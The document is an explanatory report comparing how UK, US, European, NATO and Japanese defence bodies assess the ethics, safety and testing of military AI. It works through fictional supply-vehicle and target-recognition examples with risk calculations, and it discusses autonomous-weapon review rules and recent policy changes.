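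The ministry also asks analysts to consider how other people and machines will behave around the AI, in peaceful and hostile conditions. On the track, this would include children who learn that the vehicle stops whenever they step in front of it.

The Ministry of Defence uses the term "assurance risk" for the risk that the assurance process itself is inadequate, for instance because requirements are vague or the AI's behaviour is unpredictable. If this risk is too high, teams must not use AI. For systems rated Major or above, teams should also record why they chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level.

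### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually express this test as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). JSP 936 does not set out the test for accidents, so the test applies to military AI through the wider safety regime.

The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and can decline a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

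Suppose a £20,000 radar would prevent three-quarters of the deaths expected from the supply vehicle, and the army values preventing one death at £2 million. On the fenced track in clear air, the vehicle is expected to cause 0.0008 deaths over its life.

Benefit in clear air = 0.0008 × 0.75 × £2 million = £1,200

The radar costs about 17 times the value of its benefit, so the army could probably decline it. If the radar cost £2,000, it would still cost more than the benefit is worth, but not grossly more, and the army would have to fit it. The courts have set no fixed ratio, so prices in between require judgement.

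Now take the estimate that includes smoke, which is 0.04 expected deaths.

Benefit with smoke = 0.04 × 0.75 × £2 million = £60,000

The benefit is now three times the £20,000 cost of the radar, so the army cannot justify leaving it out. If the army had never tested in smoke, it would have rejected the radar in good faith.

ALARP is more demanding than a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.001 expected deaths, the vehicle passes at 0.0008 and the army can stop improving its safety. Under ALARP, the army must keep improving it as long as worthwhile improvements are available. ALARP is also more demanding than the Globally At Least Equivalent principle. A vehicle exactly as safe as a human driver meets that principle, but it could still fail the ALARP test if a cheap radar would make it safer.

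### Where the two assessments meet

Physical harm, such as a farmer's broken leg, counts in both the ethical and safety risk assessments, because the principle of bias and harm mitigation covers physical harm as well as psychological harm and discrimination. Defence Standard 00-056 defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", which is broad enough to overlap with ethics. Under the ministry's safety rules, teams must also use JSP 892, and their assessment of a failure's consequences should reflect wider concerns in society as well as direct effects.

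The two assessments also share a risk owner. Developers must tell this person about any remaining security weaknesses and any failures they couldn't design out. Before an existing model is reused, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough information about its assumptions and known errors. But the risk owner may not have the authority to approve the ethical risk, because who can approve it depends on its rating.

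Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, should have an Ethics Manager and some form of independent ethics assurance. The Ethics Manager can also hold another job if they are competent and independent enough, and the ministry suggests that a safety or quality manager may be the best fit. Someone who holds both jobs can hear about the harvest problem in a safety meeting and raise it in an ethics review. But a person trained to prevent injuries may give less thought to filming farmers. If the two assessments conflict, the same person may also settle the matter privately and leave no record of the disagreement.

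### How they could disagree

Suppose intelligence officers start using the supply vehicle's footage to find out which farmers visit which houses. The vehicle is no more likely to hit anyone, so its safety case remains valid. But its purpose and its effect on farmers have changed, so the team must repeat the ethical assessment. The rating could rise enough to require approval from someone much more senior.

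The vehicle could also pass the ethical assessment but fail the safety case. Under human-centricity, a team can justify negative effects by showing that positive ones outweigh them, so the vehicle could pass if it spares several soldiers from ambushes and only very rarely kills a farmer. The safety case could still fail because the army left out a £2,000 radar. ALARP is a test of each available improvement, and a large overall benefit doesn't justify leaving one out.

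Ethical and safety assessments differ in another way for weapons, because the ministry distinguishes harmful effects from the intended effects of a military capability. If a missile kills the person its operator aimed at, the death is presumably not an accident, so it would not normally be a hazard in the safety case. The ethical assessment still has to include that person among the people affected.

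JSP 936 has no rule for combining the two results. Its closest instruction is to resolve discrepancies between JSPs in a way that doesn't undermine confidence in meeting the policy's intent. Each organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must also ensure that somebody identifies and manages the risks of trading ethics against operational effectiveness. Both assessments are compulsory, which suggests that a system has to satisfy both. In practice, people may mistake one approval for the other. A project manager with a letter from the Second Permanent Under-Secretary could easily assume the system is fully approved, even though the letter concerns ethical risk and the safety engineers are still waiting for the smoke tests.

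### What the ministry reports about practice

In May 2024, Ministry of Defence officials told the ministry's ethics panel, which includes experts from universities, industry and civil society, that they had recently issued JSP 936 internally. Every defence organisation was nominating a senior officer to be accountable for AI ethics, and guidance on ethical risk assessment was still to come, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

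The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the first public report by its Responsible AI Senior Officers. When it came out in October 2025, 17 organisations had such an officer, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. The officers set up governance and submit annual statements backed by evidence, but they don't test or certify systems. They described the ministry's progress as being at "a formative stage".

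The biggest problem the officers reported was a shortage of qualified and experienced staff, which all their statements mentioned. The shortage matters for both assessments because the directive leaves so much to judgement. A risk owner who has to decide whether 95% or 99% confidence is enough needs to understand the difference, or have an adviser who does. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The officers also reported that turning general policy into guidance for specific uses was unfinished.

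Organisations handle AI ethics differently. The report describes this variation as appropriate to the ethical risks they hold, but gives no comparison that would let a reader check this. It does not disclose how many systems received each rating, or give an example of an assessment that stopped or changed a project. It also has little on safety cases. The toolkit explains how ethical considerations can raise or lower traditional risks such as health and safety, but the report includes no worked example of a team combining the two.

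The cover note to JSP 936 describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Organisations that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A "must" in the text is therefore not proof that teams already meet the requirement.

Some of the missing tools have since appeared. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook from the Defence AI Centre with templates for two kinds of record. A model card covers one model's purpose, performance and limitations, while a system card covers the risks and surroundings of the whole system. The supply vehicle's miss rate would go on the model card, and the smoke, the brakes and the farmers would go on the system card. The handbook's section on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

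Contracts are another gap. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that JSP 936's requirements for monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and for continued assurance when a model changes haven't yet become concrete contract terms. If the army's contract does not oblige the manufacturer to share test results for each new version of the detector, the army may be unable to keep either assessment up to date. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a report by Cockburn and Farrow, who reviewed the directive's requirements and found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and human-AI interaction. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

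It is also hard to tell how well staff follow the rules. JSP 936 requires documents to state when AI helped to produce them, although low-risk use of common office tools is out of scope. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify AI output. Without a central record, the ministry would struggle to show that staff label documents correctly, even if they do.

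The number of systems to assess is likely to grow. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the government has allocated more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. JSP 936 already requires testing within the ministry. The lack of openness is the bigger problem, because without published ratings outsiders cannot tell whether a high ethical risk has ever kept a system out of service.

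## How does US defence connect AI principles, testing and system safety?

The US Department of Defense has a set of AI principles, voluntary tools for applying them, rules for testing, a safety standard and an approval process for autonomous weapons. It has no single directive like the UK's JSP 936, which requires both an ethical and a safety assessment of the same project. Kapusta and colleagues write that the department has traditionally run its performance tests, safety evaluations, cybersecurity authorisations and ethics reviews in isolation from each other. The department now also calls itself the Department of War, the name used in its recent documents.

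In a fictional example, an armoured vehicle has a target-recognition aid. A camera scans the landscape, and software draws a box around anything it classifies as an enemy vehicle. The gunner decides whether to fire. The aid raises many false alarms. Its training images include friendly vehicles in forests but hardly any in deserts, and a gunner who trusts it could fire on his own side. All figures about the aid are also fictional.

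| Instrument | What it assesses | Form of the result | Can it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI ethical principles | Whether the department develops and uses AI responsibly | None of their own; other documents apply them | Not by themselves |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | How well a project follows the principles | A record of concerns and what the team did about them | No, it is voluntary |
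| Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) | Risks of many kinds, from faulty data to political fallout | Scores to compare with thresholds | No, but a bad score should go to someone more senior |
| Test and evaluation | Performance, and usefulness in realistic conditions | Test reports | It can delay a major programme |
| MIL-STD-882E | Hazards | A risk level and an official's acceptance | Yes, if the official refuses |
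| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Approval or refusal by senior officials | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

### Principles and a voluntary toolkit

The department adopted its five principles in February 2020. They commit it to AI that is:

- responsible, so people use care and stay answerable for what the AI does
- equitable, so developers take steps to limit unintended bias
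- traceable, so staff understand the technology and can check how developers built it
- reliable, so each system has defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within them
- governable, so people can switch off a system that misbehaves.

The missing desert images fall under the "equitable" principle, which covers any unintended bias, including a tendency to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, and not just unfairness to people. Safety falls under the "reliable" principle, as something to test.

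In 2022 the department published a plan with 64 lines of effort for putting the principles into practice. The Responsible AI Toolkit followed in 2023. It guides a team through assessing its project, from setting out the relevant values to monitoring the finished system, and the team logs and tracks its concerns. For the target-recognition aid, a developer could record the lack of desert images and assign someone to collect more. If nobody collected them, the toolkit would not give anyone the power to withhold the aid from the army.

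### What DAGR's scores mean

The toolkit's website also carries the Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR). A team using DAGR lists risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. The team starts with data, because flawed data can undermine all the later layers, and then moves through infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the operation of the model. The desert images should therefore come up early in the process.

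The team rates each risk by probability and consequence, chooses a response, and rates the risk again to get a residual score. The team itself defines what counts as an extreme, major, modest or minor consequence. A likely risk with extreme consequences scores 12 and a very unlikely one with extreme consequences scores 4, so the scores probably come from multiplying two numbers between 1 and 4. The team then adds up the scores under each heading.

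DAGR lets the decision maker set the acceptable scores. In one example, every individual risk must score below 6, every heading must total below 30, and there must be no risk of harm to people or the environment. If a system doesn't meet the thresholds, the team should "appropriately" escalate the decision on whether to field it, but the guide doesn't specify to whom.

Suppose the aid will examine friendly vehicles 2,000 times over its service life and label them as enemy 1% of the time. The gunner fires in response to one in 500 of those wrong labels, and each mistaken shot kills one person.

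Expected friendly deaths = 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.04

Under MIL-STD-882E, this risk is High, like that of the unfenced supply vehicle, so it would go to the service's senior acquisition official. DAGR's lowest probability band runs from zero to about 20%, so the same risk is "very unlikely" and scores 4. If the aid mislabels 4% of friendly vehicles in the desert, expected deaths there rise to 0.16 over the same number of encounters, but the score is still 4. A minor nuisance that happens almost every day would apparently also score 4.

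The aid would still fail the example thresholds, because they allow no risk of harm to people. But hardly any weapon could meet that condition, so a decision maker would have to replace it, perhaps with a limit on expected deaths. The wide bands may be adequate for software that drafts routine reports, where a one-in-ten chance of an embarrassing mistake could be tolerable. But a weapon aid that might kill one soldier per 25 systems would fall in the same band as one that might kill one per 2,500.

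DAGR's text rules out using it as a clearance. Its questions are not "go/no-go criteria" or an authority to operate, which is an official's formal permission to run a system after reviewing its security risks. MIL-STD-882E does require a clearance, because a programme can't expose people to a hazard until the risk has been formally accepted.

### What a test report can settle

Developmental testers look for faults while engineers can still change the design. Operational testers have ordinary soldiers use the system in realistic conditions to find out whether it helps them do their jobs. In December 2024, the department issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

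Operational testing matters for the false alarms because their effect depends on what the camera sees. Suppose it passes 10 enemy vehicles and 400 other objects in a day. It finds nine of the enemy vehicles and wrongly marks 5% of the other objects:

False alarms = 400 × 0.05 = 20

The gunner therefore sees 29 boxes, 20 of them wrong. A developer could describe the same aid as 90% sensitive with a 5% false-alarm rate, which sounds much better. Operational testers might also find that gunners start to ignore the boxes after a few hours, which could leave an enemy vehicle undetected, or that under fire they shoot before checking, which is a hazard to friendly forces.

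Whether 20 false alarms a day is acceptable depends on the requirements the army set before the test. For major weapons programmes, US law bars production beyond an initial low rate until operational testing is complete. The law does not require the system to do well in testing, but the test office must report the results to Congress. A bad report can damage a programme's reputation and give officials good reason to stop it, but the test office cannot make that decision itself.

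### When Directive 3000.09 applies

The Department of Defense comes closest to joining these tasks in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires rigorous, realistic testing and legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must also design for system safety in accordance with MIL-STD-882E and, where a weapon uses AI, follow the AI principles.

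The directive aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), uses that term to cover force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. Shooting a friendly vehicle or a farmer's truck by mistake would count, and the directive treats both as failures that should be prevented, much as a safety engineer would.

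The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it. Most such weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating conditions can require a new review.

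Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The revision also created a working group to help programmes through the process. Breaking Defense also reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said at a briefing that senior reviewers would still make the final decision.

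The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Congress has since addressed notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so the public can't check how often reviewers reject one.

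Our target-recognition aid would not need the senior review. The gunner selects each target, so the armed vehicle is semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. The army would still have to test the vehicle and have lawyers review it. If the army added a mode in which the gun fired at every boxed object unless the gunner objected within three seconds, the vehicle would become an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It would then need the senior reviewers' approval unless an exemption for defensive systems applied.

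A gunner with three seconds to accept or reject a box may not exercise much more judgement than one with three seconds to object to it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software "kill chain", which runs from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the existing directive, because people routinely confuse its categories. Either change could help with the aid, but too broad a definition might require senior officials to review every map application that suggested a target.

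### Where the aid's three problems end up

| Problem | Toolkit and DAGR | Test report | Safety records under MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms a day | A technological or operational risk with a score | Main record: the rate, the test conditions and how gunners reacted | A possible cause of a mistaken shot |
| Few desert images of friendly vehicles | Main record: a data risk and a plan to correct it | Visible only if testers report desert results separately | Another possible cause |
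| Gunner fires on a friendly vehicle | An operational risk with a score | Evidence from trials that include friendly vehicles | Main record: a hazard with a risk level, mitigations and the name of whoever accepted it |

If the aid gained its autonomous mode, the senior reviewers could ask for evidence from all three columns. Without that mode, the programme office has to connect the columns itself.

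Suppose a data scientist records in the toolkit that desert images are missing. The testers work in a forest and report that the aid mislabels 1% of friendly vehicles. The safety engineer uses this figure to calculate 0.04 expected deaths, and the army sends the aid to a desert. Each person has worked correctly from the information available, but the safety calculation is too low by a factor of four. The simplest remedy is to list the missing images as a cause of the friendly-fire hazard. Somebody would then have to test the aid in a desert or justify fielding it without that test.

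A lower false-alarm rate would not necessarily reduce the danger to friendly forces. If developers trained the aid to ignore rocks and farm buildings, false alarms might fall from 20 a day to five while the aid still mislabelled 1% of friendly vehicles. Gunners might then check the boxes less because they trusted them more.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. Hegseth said this would remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. Both sides could cite a separate review of weapons testing by the Government Accountability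 Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review describes the testers' current role as reactive and recommends policy changes that would let them help programmes deliver faster.

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for the AI principles and oversees their use. In August 2025, the department made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

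In January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. According to GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models free from usage restrictions that may limit lawful military applications, and made models' objectivity a main criterion for buying them. Defense One (2026) is more critical and interprets the strategy as treating "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as "blockers" to remove. It quotes a section heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and reports that contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

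The new meaning has little to do with the old one. A model could have no usage restrictions and still misclassify friendly vehicles as enemy ones in the desert. But the strategy apparently did not withdraw the 2020 principles, and GAO still describes Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. DAGR also remains online, but its passages on climate change and social equity fit poorly with the current leadership's priorities, so programme managers may be unsure how much of it to follow.

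The White House followed in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and the related guidance. The new memorandum gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the department had apparently not published a new version by early December. The 2023 directive therefore seems to remain in force, as do MIL-STD-882E and the voluntary tools.

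The memorandum also ordered two further documents within 120 days, one on AI risk management and assurance and the other on standard test methods. This keeps the familiar division between risk and testing, but the first document is mainly about security risk, since its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each of those words, but it does not define safety. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so the target-recognition aid could count as reliable even if it failed in a desert, as long as nobody had required it to work there.

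Another clause requires the department to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The administration wants to prevent a supplier from withdrawing a tool in the middle of a mission. But if the aid's manufacturer discovered the desert problem after delivery, it would need the government's approval to switch the aid off or change the model.

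To justify its approach, the memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and for dangerous dependence on single suppliers. It argues that AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, while rivals deploy autonomous systems with little human oversight. It also promises rigorous testing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The Council on Foreign Relations page for Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

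### Who checks the work?

The department has few people left to check whether projects follow the principles. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That month the department counted 378 uses of AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) relays GAO's finding that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April. About 55% were therefore complete, against the department's target of 76% by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. The council that coordinated the work had also gone months without meeting.

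The AI office tracked these tasks but had no metrics for how well the department was implementing Responsible AI. Some of the projects GAO examined involved target recognition, but finishing all 64 tasks would not show that a target-recognition aid worked in the desert. GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles, set how often it should meet, and address the staff shortage. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials said AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

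The senior reviewers may soon have more to do. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 to bring together its scattered drone programmes (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate panel has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

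NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, who calls for careful deliberation about military AI before "we just run head on into it". It also quotes a defence official, who says that the military keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this for autonomous capabilities. The 2023 directive guarantees less than the official suggests. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets once switched on.

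## What do European, Japanese, Australian and Indian defence bodies assess?

Under the US military standard, the severity and likelihood of a mishap determine which official must accept the risk. Defence bodies in Europe, Japan, Australia and India have published guidance that starts from other questions, such as whether training data resembles the battlefield or whether the AI influences a weapon. The fictional supply vehicle, which could kill a farmer but carries no weapon, would get much closer scrutiny under some of this guidance than under the rest.

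### Europe's 45 properties

The European Defence Agency helps EU countries cooperate on military equipment and research. In May 2025 it released *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper by a working group from defence ministries, manufacturers and universities. The group offers the paper as "food for thought", so no ministry has to follow it.

The group proposes that military buyers assess an AI system's technical risks before the critical design review, when they examine the detailed design. Engineers build mitigations into that design, and testers later measure whether the mitigations work. Stakeholders then decide whether to accept the residual risk. To connect these steps, the group links each risk to one or more properties, such as reliability, and uses the metrics for those properties to judge the mitigations.

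The European Defence Agency's annex on properties defines them and suggests ways to measure them. These are five of the 45:

| Property | Meaning | Suggested metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system consistently behaves as intended | Five kinds of test, including tests on unfamiliar data |
| Resilience | It recovers quickly after an incident | Mean time to recovery |
| Availability | Authorised users can use it on demand | Mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery) |
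| Bias | It treats some people, groups or objects systematically differently | "A statistical approach" |
| Autonomy | It achieves goals without external control | None |

If the supply vehicle ran for 90 hours between failures and took 10 hours to repair, its availability would be 90 ÷ (90 + 10), or 90%, even if it were dangerous for all of those 90 hours.

Safety is not one of the 45 properties, and 14 of the 45 have no metric. The annex's "Safety Properties" chapter covers autonomy, certification, national sovereignty and self-protection against tampering, but it gives no metric for any of them, so a tester could not use it to measure the danger to farmers.

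The European Defence Agency's annex on risks connects safety to accuracy, robustness, integrity, reliability and several other qualities. It says that even when a model has all these properties, someone still has to manage the risks through safety assessments and changes to designs or procedures. The working group therefore treats good measurements as a step towards safety, and risk management as a separate task that follows.

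### Training data that doesn't match the real world

The annex describes 18 risks, from poor labelling to soldiers losing skills because they rely on AI. Each entry gives the possible damage, the related metrics and some mitigations. One entry covers data that poorly approximates the real world.

| Part of the entry | What it contains | For the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Different weather or light; too many or too few examples of something; a different sensor position or resolution; sparse data | The manufacturer trained the detector on daylight images from a higher camera |
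| Damage | Poor performance or robustness in the field, and unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases | The detector misses more people at dusk |
| Metrics | Bias, reliability and reproducibility | Compare the miss rate at noon with the miss rate at dusk |
| Mitigations | Collect varied data and fill gaps with synthetic data; test in realistic and degraded conditions; retrain on errors; follow labelling guidelines; detect unfamiliar inputs during use | Film the track at dusk, and make the vehicle recognise when its camera sees something unlike its training images |

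The reliability tests suit this problem well because a detector that worked only on the daylight images would do badly on several of them. Testers check performance on data like the training data, then on slightly different data, perhaps including the images from dusk. They also check whether the system can recognise very different data, such as images with thick smoke, whether its stated confidence is accurate, and whether it resists manipulated inputs.

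Reproducibility is less useful here because it only measures whether engineers get similar results when they rebuild the model from the same data. Ten detectors trained on the same daylight images could agree almost perfectly while all missing the same farmers at dusk.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is probably the mitigation that protects farmers most directly, but only if the vehicle responds to them. The entry doesn't specify a response, so the vehicle's engineers would have to decide that it should stop, and then check that a sudden stop was safe.

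The damage in this entry is poor system performance, and none of the 18 entries mentions injury or death. The annex's introduction defines safety risks as those that may affect people, equipment or the environment, but most entries describe only the software's wrong output. An analyst would have to work out what each wrong output could do to a person.

### What a list without ratings leaves out

None of the entries rates likelihood or severity, either. Suppose the supply vehicle's detector misses 2% of people in daylight and 10% at dusk. The track is fenced, so the vehicle meets four people in its working life. The backup brake uses a laser, so its failure rate is 1% in either light.

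At one camp, a quarter of the encounters happen at dusk:

Average miss rate = 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

Expected deaths = 4 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0016

At a second camp, the army delivers mostly at midday, and only one encounter in 40 happens at dusk:

Average miss rate = 0.975 × 2% + 0.025 × 10% = 2.2%

Expected deaths = 4 × 0.022 × 0.01 = 0.00088

In the US military's example bands, the risk is High at the first camp and Serious at the second. The annex entry would be the same for both camps, and for an office program that sorted old photographs and couldn't injure anyone.

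Without ratings, a team can't use the list to decide which risk to reduce first or when it has done enough. Filming 500 people at dusk and filming 5,000 would both count as collecting more varied data, but they could leave very different levels of risk.

It makes sense to leave ratings out of a general list, because the working group couldn't know how often a future vehicle would drive at dusk, and a standard rating might mislead a team that copied it. But the annex could have included blank spaces for teams to fill in likelihood and severity. It only says, at the end of its safety overview, that guidelines and regulations should define risk levels using the system's autonomy and the likelihood and severity of hazards.

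The white paper includes an example of evaluating residual risk, so the group expects somebody to carry out that evaluation. The paper describes the annex as a starting point and recommends that European defence bodies develop an AI risk management framework and a shared repository of risks. Until they do, a buyer could use the annex to find possible causes of harm and a matrix like the US one to rate the harm.

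### Retraining overnight

The working group argues that armed forces may need to update AI much faster than civilian companies do. In its example, an enemy covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. The AI on a fighter aircraft has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it no longer detects the batteries. The air force wants a retrained model before the next mission.

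Repeating every test could take too long. The group says certification authorities will have to help find a new approach that balances the safety of the system and its users against the aims of the mission. It recommends clear stages of testing in controlled environments, followed by gradual introduction into live missions.

A quick test might show that the new model finds the camouflaged batteries without showing that it has also started to label greenhouses as batteries, which would endanger anyone inside. To approve the update by morning, an official would need a set of greenhouse images and a limit on such errors agreed in advance, but the white paper doesn't provide a limit.

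The group also distinguishes safety from survivability, an aircraft's ability to survive attack. It associates safety with accidental hazards and survivability with hostile ones, and it classes survivability as critical to the mission. This distinction suits armour and decoy flares better than it suits a detector. If an insurgent hung a printed pattern on the fence that hid people from the supply vehicle's camera, and the vehicle killed the farmer, the cause would be hostile but the harm would be the same as in an accident. The annex on risks includes attacks of this kind, so a team using both documents should also include the farmer's death in its safety records.

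### NATO's missing standard

NATO has spent nearly four years developing a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO (2023) announced in February that its new Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board had met to begin the work and planned to finish by the end of the year. The standard would set concrete checks for NATO's six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

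The standard has apparently still not appeared. The timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated on 9 November 2026, includes the start of work on the standard but not its completion. Since 2025, NATO has also had a plan for its members to adopt new technologies within 24 months, and at least that long has passed since the standard was due.

In the board's published remit, NATO asks for a process standard, so a certificate would probably cover an organisation's procedures, as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, and not the safety of a particular vehicle. NATO's own bodies will have to comply once the board issues the standard, but member countries can choose whether to use the board's tools. Until then, the people in charge of NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own work against the principles.

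Under its remit, the board must also avoid creating unnecessary barriers to adopting AI "at the speed of relevance". NATO argues that responsible practices will make its systems safer and more reliable, and so give it an advantage over rivals. That may be true over several years, but a project manager with a deadline next month may still see getting a certificate as a delay.

None of NATO's six principles is named after safety, but its revised AI strategy of July 2024 says that test facilities must be able to determine whether AI can be used safely and in accordance with the principles. This wording treats safety and compliance with the principles as separate questions. The strategy gives no method for answering either, and it lists best practices for testing and certification as something still to be developed.

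### Japan looks for a weapon

Japan's Ministry of Defense published its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* in June 2025. It covers machine learning in defence equipment, from the first concept to the end of development, and mainly applies to prototypes.

The ministry first asks whether the AI's output affects a function with "destructive capability" anywhere in the wider system. If it does, the project needs a legal and policy review, then a technical review. Otherwise, the ministry classes the system as low-risk, and the project office carries out its own assessment.

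*The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), the ministry's summary, shows how close these categories can be. It pictures a group of uncrewed ground vehicles that carry supplies, transport patients, gather information and destroy enemy vehicles. The guideline would probably sort such vehicles like this:

| Fictional system | Effect of the AI's output | Likely route |
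|---|---|---|
| Our supply vehicle | Operates the brakes | Low-risk, with self-assessment |
| A scout that sends target positions to an armed vehicle | Helps to aim a weapon | Both reviews |
| A vehicle that finds and shoots people with no human involvement | Fires a weapon | Cancelled after the legal and policy review |

The ministry explains that it chose the categories with lethal autonomous weapons in mind, which suggests that the high-risk group is meant for weapons. "Low-risk" therefore describes how closely the AI is connected to a weapon. A strict reader might still put the supply vehicle in the high-risk group, because a two-tonne vehicle can be destructive without a gun. Under the US military standard, the severity of a collision with the same vehicle would be rated Catastrophic.

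The arrangement is reasonable if other safety rules cover the vehicle's brakes. The ministry compares self-assessment to its conventional risk management, so it presumably doesn't intend the guideline to replace those rules. But an official who saw only "low-risk" on a form could mistake it for a safety rating.

### The review that can cancel a project

The legal and policy review takes place before a project starts, at a meeting that includes legal experts. The reviewers consider whether the planned weapon could be used lawfully, for example whether the concept distinguishes military targets from civilians, includes measures to prevent excessive civilian harm, and allows precautions before and during an attack. They also check that the project is not a lethal autonomous weapon that operates with no human involvement.

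If the project fails the assessment, the ministry cancels it. There is nothing to test at this stage, so test results cannot change the outcome. A weapon that operated with no human involvement would fail even if engineers could prove that it would never choose the wrong target.

The boundary is open to interpretation, because the ministry requires "an appropriate level of human judgment" and Japan's reviewers will have to decide how much human involvement is enough. US Directive 3000.09 uses a very similar phrase and still allows autonomous weapons. The ministry also says it may revise its criterion as international discussions develop.

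### Reliability and safety in Japan's technical review

High-risk projects that pass then go through a technical review at several milestones, such as before the ministry approves the design, before testing and before operation. Reviewers use seven requirements (B-1 to B-7), which contain 17 questions in total.

| Requirement | Questions | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 Human responsibility | 3 | Clear roles, and suitable control by the operator |
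| B-2 Operator's understanding | 3 | Ways to learn the system and avoid relying on it too much |
| B-3 Fairness | 2 | Requirements for the data, and bias within an acceptable level |
| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | 2 | Records of data and algorithms, and a named person to account for them |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | 5 | Varied metrics, realistic data, dependable connected equipment, easy maintenance and security |
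| B-6 Safety | 1 | A mechanism to reduce the risk of malfunction or serious accident |
| B-7 Law | 1 | Measures to prevent unlawful use |

Reliability and safety are separate requirements, so meeting one does not show that a system meets the other. A weapon's software could identify targets accurately in every test and still fail the safety requirement, B-6, if its designers had given it no safety mechanism.

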